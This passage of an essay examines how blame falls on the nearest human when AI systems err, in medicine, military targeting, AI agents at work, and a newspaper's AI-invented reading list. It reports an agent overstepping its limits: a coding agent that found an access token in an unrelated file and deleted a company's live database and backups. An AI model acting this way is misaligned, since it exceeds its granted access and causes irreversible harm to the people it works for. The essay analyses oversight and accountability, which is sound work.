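The hospital therefore usually pays, so "sink" is a slightly misleading name for the doctor. But a court must find her negligent before her employer owes anything for her actions, so she still bears the finding of fault and the distress it causes. The vendor benefits most, as Elish's account of humans shielding technology would suggest. However, Lawton and colleagues infer this from how the law works and do not describe a case in which it has happened.

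*Accidental injustice* (2024) predicts that courts in England and Wales would probably hold clinicians solely negligent for harm caused by software defects. That may be too pessimistic. *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, a guide by the law firm Browne Jacobson, explains that English courts judge doctors by the Bolam test, under which doctors meet the standard if a responsible group of their peers would have done the same. While opinion about an AI tool is divided, doctors could probably find respectable colleagues who would have made the same choice, whether they followed the tool or ignored it. The protection would weaken once nearly all doctors made the same choice.

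Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, warns in a statement quoted by Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* that clinicians risk a negligence claim if they wrongly reject an AI's advice, and risk becoming the liability sink if they wrongly follow it. The organisation has an interest in the matter, but mock jurors did judge radiologists harshly for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. Judges decide negligence cases in England, and they may be more willing than jurors to ask how often the AI raises false alarms.

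One remedy is risk pooling, in which clinicians and software companies share the cost of AI-related harm through insurance. The insurance would compensate patients without a long dispute over who was at fault, but a software company would have little reason to reduce its errors if its premiums did not rise with them.

Lawton and colleagues also suggest that the software could predict the patient's blood test results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient could then discuss the predictions and decide together. The doctor would still be liable, but for a decision that she understood and had largely made herself. This is a better design because it uses what she knows about the patient. However, it does not help her detect a wrong prediction, and Lawton and colleagues accept that product law would have to change to deal with defective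 information.

Serious errors can harm clinicians psychologically as well as legally. Doctors involved in one often feel responsible even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from what went wrong can help them, but if nobody can explain the AI's mistake, the only lesson may be to stop using the AI.

### Operators in war

Soldiers can suffer in a similar way. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (Devitt, 2022) describes how AI could cause moral injury in the people who select or approve targets. Moral injury is the lasting distress of someone who has done, witnessed or failed to prevent something they believe to be deeply wrong. When soldiers kill civilians, armies make the excuse that the killers were "bad apples", who did it on purpose, or "mad apples", who had lost the ability to make sound decisions. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers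 whom the military has put in a position where they can hardly act well.

Suppose software combines thermal images, locations and past movements to suggest who is meeting in a building and why. An operator approves a strike, and the dead turn out to be a family. Like the York researchers, Devitt thinks that blame requires knowledge and control. She adds that misinformed people are not to blame unless they avoided finding out the truth. If the operator had no other source of information and a few seconds to decide, she had little knowledge or control. But the operator still approved the strike, and she may think about it for the rest of her life.

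Devitt expects society to punish operators, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the system largely escape punishment. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argued that much of the civilian harm in war comes from rules of engagement, standard procedures and choices of weapon. Yet armies tend to blame individuals for disproportionate harm.

The law makes it less certain that an operator who approved a mistaken strike will be punished. Armies may lawfully harm civilians if the harm is incidental to a military objective and not excessive, and it is very hard to prove that a soldier killed them deliberately. The operator may therefore face no charge. In that case the concept of a moral crumple zone fits her poorly, because nobody else is blaming her. She can still develop moral injury, since it depends on what she thinks she has done, and public blame would presumably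 make it worse.

Devitt's remedies come from workplace safety. She proposes that researchers ask about responsibility in interviews that take people step by step through a past decision, and that militaries assess targeting jobs for psychological risks. This rightly puts the duty on the employer. It might also reveal, before anyone is blamed at an inquiry, that operators feel responsible for choices that the software and their commanders had effectively made.

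Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would probably find these remedies too narrow. She traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return, and understands it as a relation in which people answer to those their actions affect. In her view, debates about "responsible AI" have turned this into a list of legal and technical requirements for weapons. She would rather ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future.

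Devitt's interviews could show how much the operator understood, but not whether an army should be choosing targets at that speed. That is Schwarz's question, and it is of little help to a commander planning tomorrow's shift. The two approaches are compatible, but Schwarz's has to come first, because good job design and counselling do not make a bad targeting system acceptable.

Similar problems arise with drones that search for disaster victims. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the literature on people who supervise swarms of drones, and warns that blame tends to fall on the nearest operator unless an organisation assigns responsibilities explicitly. It also describes how legal principles such as "meaningful human control" become procedures, and then prompts on a screen that the operator has to confirm. The operator remains formally responsible but may have no practical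 way to interrupt or disagree.

### Naming an owner for an AI agent

Many office workers may soon have to confirm similar prompts from AI agents. According to BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025), 10 per cent of organisations in a global survey had given AI decision-making powers, and respondents expected the share to reach 35 per cent in three years.

*How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company whose software serves car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jeremy Crane, gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had searched for and found in an unrelated file. The deletion destroyed the company's live database and its backups, and Crane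 was still restoring service thirty hours later.

Management advice increasingly recommends naming a person accountable for what an agent does. In September 2026 MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts (described in *The Moral Crumple Zone*, SmarterArticles, 2026). Seventy-two per cent agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, warned that talk of agents "deciding" makes it easier for companies and governments to escape responsibility. The article's recommendations included "Name a human accountable for every decision" and "Govern the system, not the agent".

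Naming someone in advance to answer for an AI agent gives that person a reason to check its permissions, and lets a customer harmed by the agent know whom to ask. Without a name, people can easily assume that somebody else is dealing with the risk. Medsker and Virmani (2026) write in *The accountability vacuum* that when such systems fail, "the failure is everyone’s and no one’s". They also point out that an agent's "decision" to delete something depends on permissions that a human defined and a deployment that a human authorised.

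But a company can put a name on a form much more easily than it can give that person control. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed sixteen American workers who regularly used AI systems, and sorted the systems' roles by who made the decision and who had to answer for it:

| The AI's role | Workers | Who decides | What the worker answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | The doctor | Her own decision |
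| Arbiter | Five bank workers | The system | Explaining its decision to the customer |
| Manager | Five workers in restaurants, recruitment, marketing and supply chains | The system, by default | Any departure from its output |

The bank workers were in the most awkward position, because they had to tell customers whether the software had approved or refused their loans. One said of refused applicants, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another had seen two very similar applicants get different answers and did not know why. Some thought the software had missed important circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency, but they had few ways to correct it. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record".

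In the "manager" role, staff had the formal power to override the AI's output but had to justify using it. A recruiting director said that once the recommendation appeared, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". Overriding the system is therefore harder than following it, but someone in his position would probably still share the blame for a bad hire if he followed it.

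The doctors felt they were still making the decisions, and one radiologist described the AI as in the background. This suggests that the liability sink is, for now, more of a legal risk than a description of how doctors experience their work. However, this evidence comes from six American doctors and can't establish whether the same is true in Britain.

The study also drew each role mostly from one kind of workplace, so it is hard to separate the role from the industry. The loan software was not an agent in the sense that PocketOS's was. Lee and colleagues call it "agentic" because of its place in the work, regardless of its technical independence. Having to explain a refusal is also a milder burden than taking the blame for an accident. Still, the interviews show how a person can become answerable for a decision without gaining any power over it.

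A longer field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology had similar findings, according to SmarterArticles. Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić wrote in Harvard Business Review in July 2026 that companies expect workers to justify and defend AI decisions they did not make.

Agents make the problem worse because they act in sequences. SmarterArticles also describes a paper in the journal *Digital Society* that calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility drains away over the steps of an agent's work. Suppose one model plans a purchase, another finds a supplier and a third pays the invoice. An employee who approves only the payment may never see the bad assumption in the plan. The paper offers a conceptual framework for how this could happen and does not measure how often it does. Responsibility also does not drain away completely, because the company that connected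 the three models remains responsible for doing so.

Programmers who review code written by agents have a similar difficulty. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes companies in which agents write changes, automated tests check some of their properties, and a human formally approves them. When agents produce changes faster than people can understand them, people keep approving them, but with less and less understanding. More automated tests can make this worse, because reviewers rely on the results instead of reading the code. The paper proposes that companies change who decides what, or make someone responsible for whole batches of changes or for the system, rather than for each approval.

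That is a sensible way to reconcile the panel's two recommendations. Someone can take responsibility for the decision to use an agent and for the limits on what it may do, even though nobody can meaningfully do so for each of its thousands of small decisions.

### The powers that make ownership real

Suppose PocketOS had employed an engineer and named her as the agent's owner. Whether she deserved blame for the lost database would depend largely on what the company had let her do:

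| Power | How it could have helped |
|---|---|
| Limit what the agent can reach | It could not have found or used the token |
| Require approval for irreversible actions | The deletion would have waited for a person |
| Keep backups out of the agent's reach | The company could have restored its data quickly |
| Delay or refuse the deployment | She could have insisted on the other three first |

It would be fair to hold her responsible for not using these powers if she had them and enough time to act, but if the company gave her only a dashboard and put her name in a register, it would merely have chosen someone to blame. Crane, as founder, had far more authority than such an employee, but the agent used a token from an unrelated file, which suggests that even he could easily overlook something.

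Watching the agent would have been a poor substitute for restricting its access beforehand, which requires no quick reactions. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, examines three ways of overseeing agents: auditing their actions afterwards, monitoring them as they work, and steering them. The engineer could have learned from an audit why the database was gone. Monitoring would have saved it only if she had understood what the agent was about to do and stopped it in time, which is the handoff problem again.

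The owner also needs to be able to use her powers without damaging her career. One way to check this is to ask when an owner last stopped an agent or narrowed its permissions, and how her managers reacted. If no owner has ever done so, the owners probably can't stop the agents or don't dare to, though the agents may all be working perfectly. The owner of an important system should therefore usually be the manager who decided to deploy it, because that manager can pay for safeguards and delay the launch.

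Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, writes that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, but that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. If an agent evades restrictions that its owner set up carefully, the owner should explain what happened, but much of the blame may belong to the company that built it. A Harvard group has proposed sorting agents as medieval English law sorted dogs, foxes and wolves, so that liability falls on whoever controls the agent. That is fair only if nobody sold that person a dangerous agent as a safe one.

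### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

Sometimes the nearest human did make the mistake. Fortune (2025) reports that on 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a supplement with a summer reading list, and more than half of the books on it did not exist. One was *Tidewater*, supposedly by Isabel Allende. The writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI for research and not checked the results. "I can't believe I missed it because it's so obvious," he said in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* (2025).

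Buscaglia was a freelancer for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies articles to newspapers. King Features dismissed him. In an email quoted in NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*, he wrote "It's on me 100 percent" and said the mistake had "nothing to do with the Sun-Times."

He deserves most of the blame for the invented titles. He chose to use AI, and looking up each book would have taken a minute or two. Unlike a safety driver, he did not have to react within seconds, and unlike the bank workers, he could change anything before handing in his work. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI, so the company had no particular reason to look for this kind of error.

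But he did not publish the list, and he took blame for its publication that belonged to others. Nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed the supplement, and the company had not historically reviewed the inserts it bought from King Features, according to a 404 Media follow-up quoted by Willison (2025). The cover carried the Sun-Times's name and did not indicate that the content came from elsewhere, and the insert also ran in the Philadelphia Inquirer, as Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports. An editor at King Features or either newspaper could have caught the mistake by searching for a few of the titles.

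The Sun-Times did not put all the blame on him. According to Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List*, Melissa Bell, chief executive of the newspaper's parent company, Chicago Public Media, called it unacceptable that the paper had not told readers who produced the section. She also said subscribers would not be charged for that edition.

Calling Buscaglia a moral crumple zone would stretch the term, because he had nearly complete control over what he wrote. The case would be different if King Features had told him to use AI and had set deadlines that left no time for checking, but none of these accounts suggests that it did.
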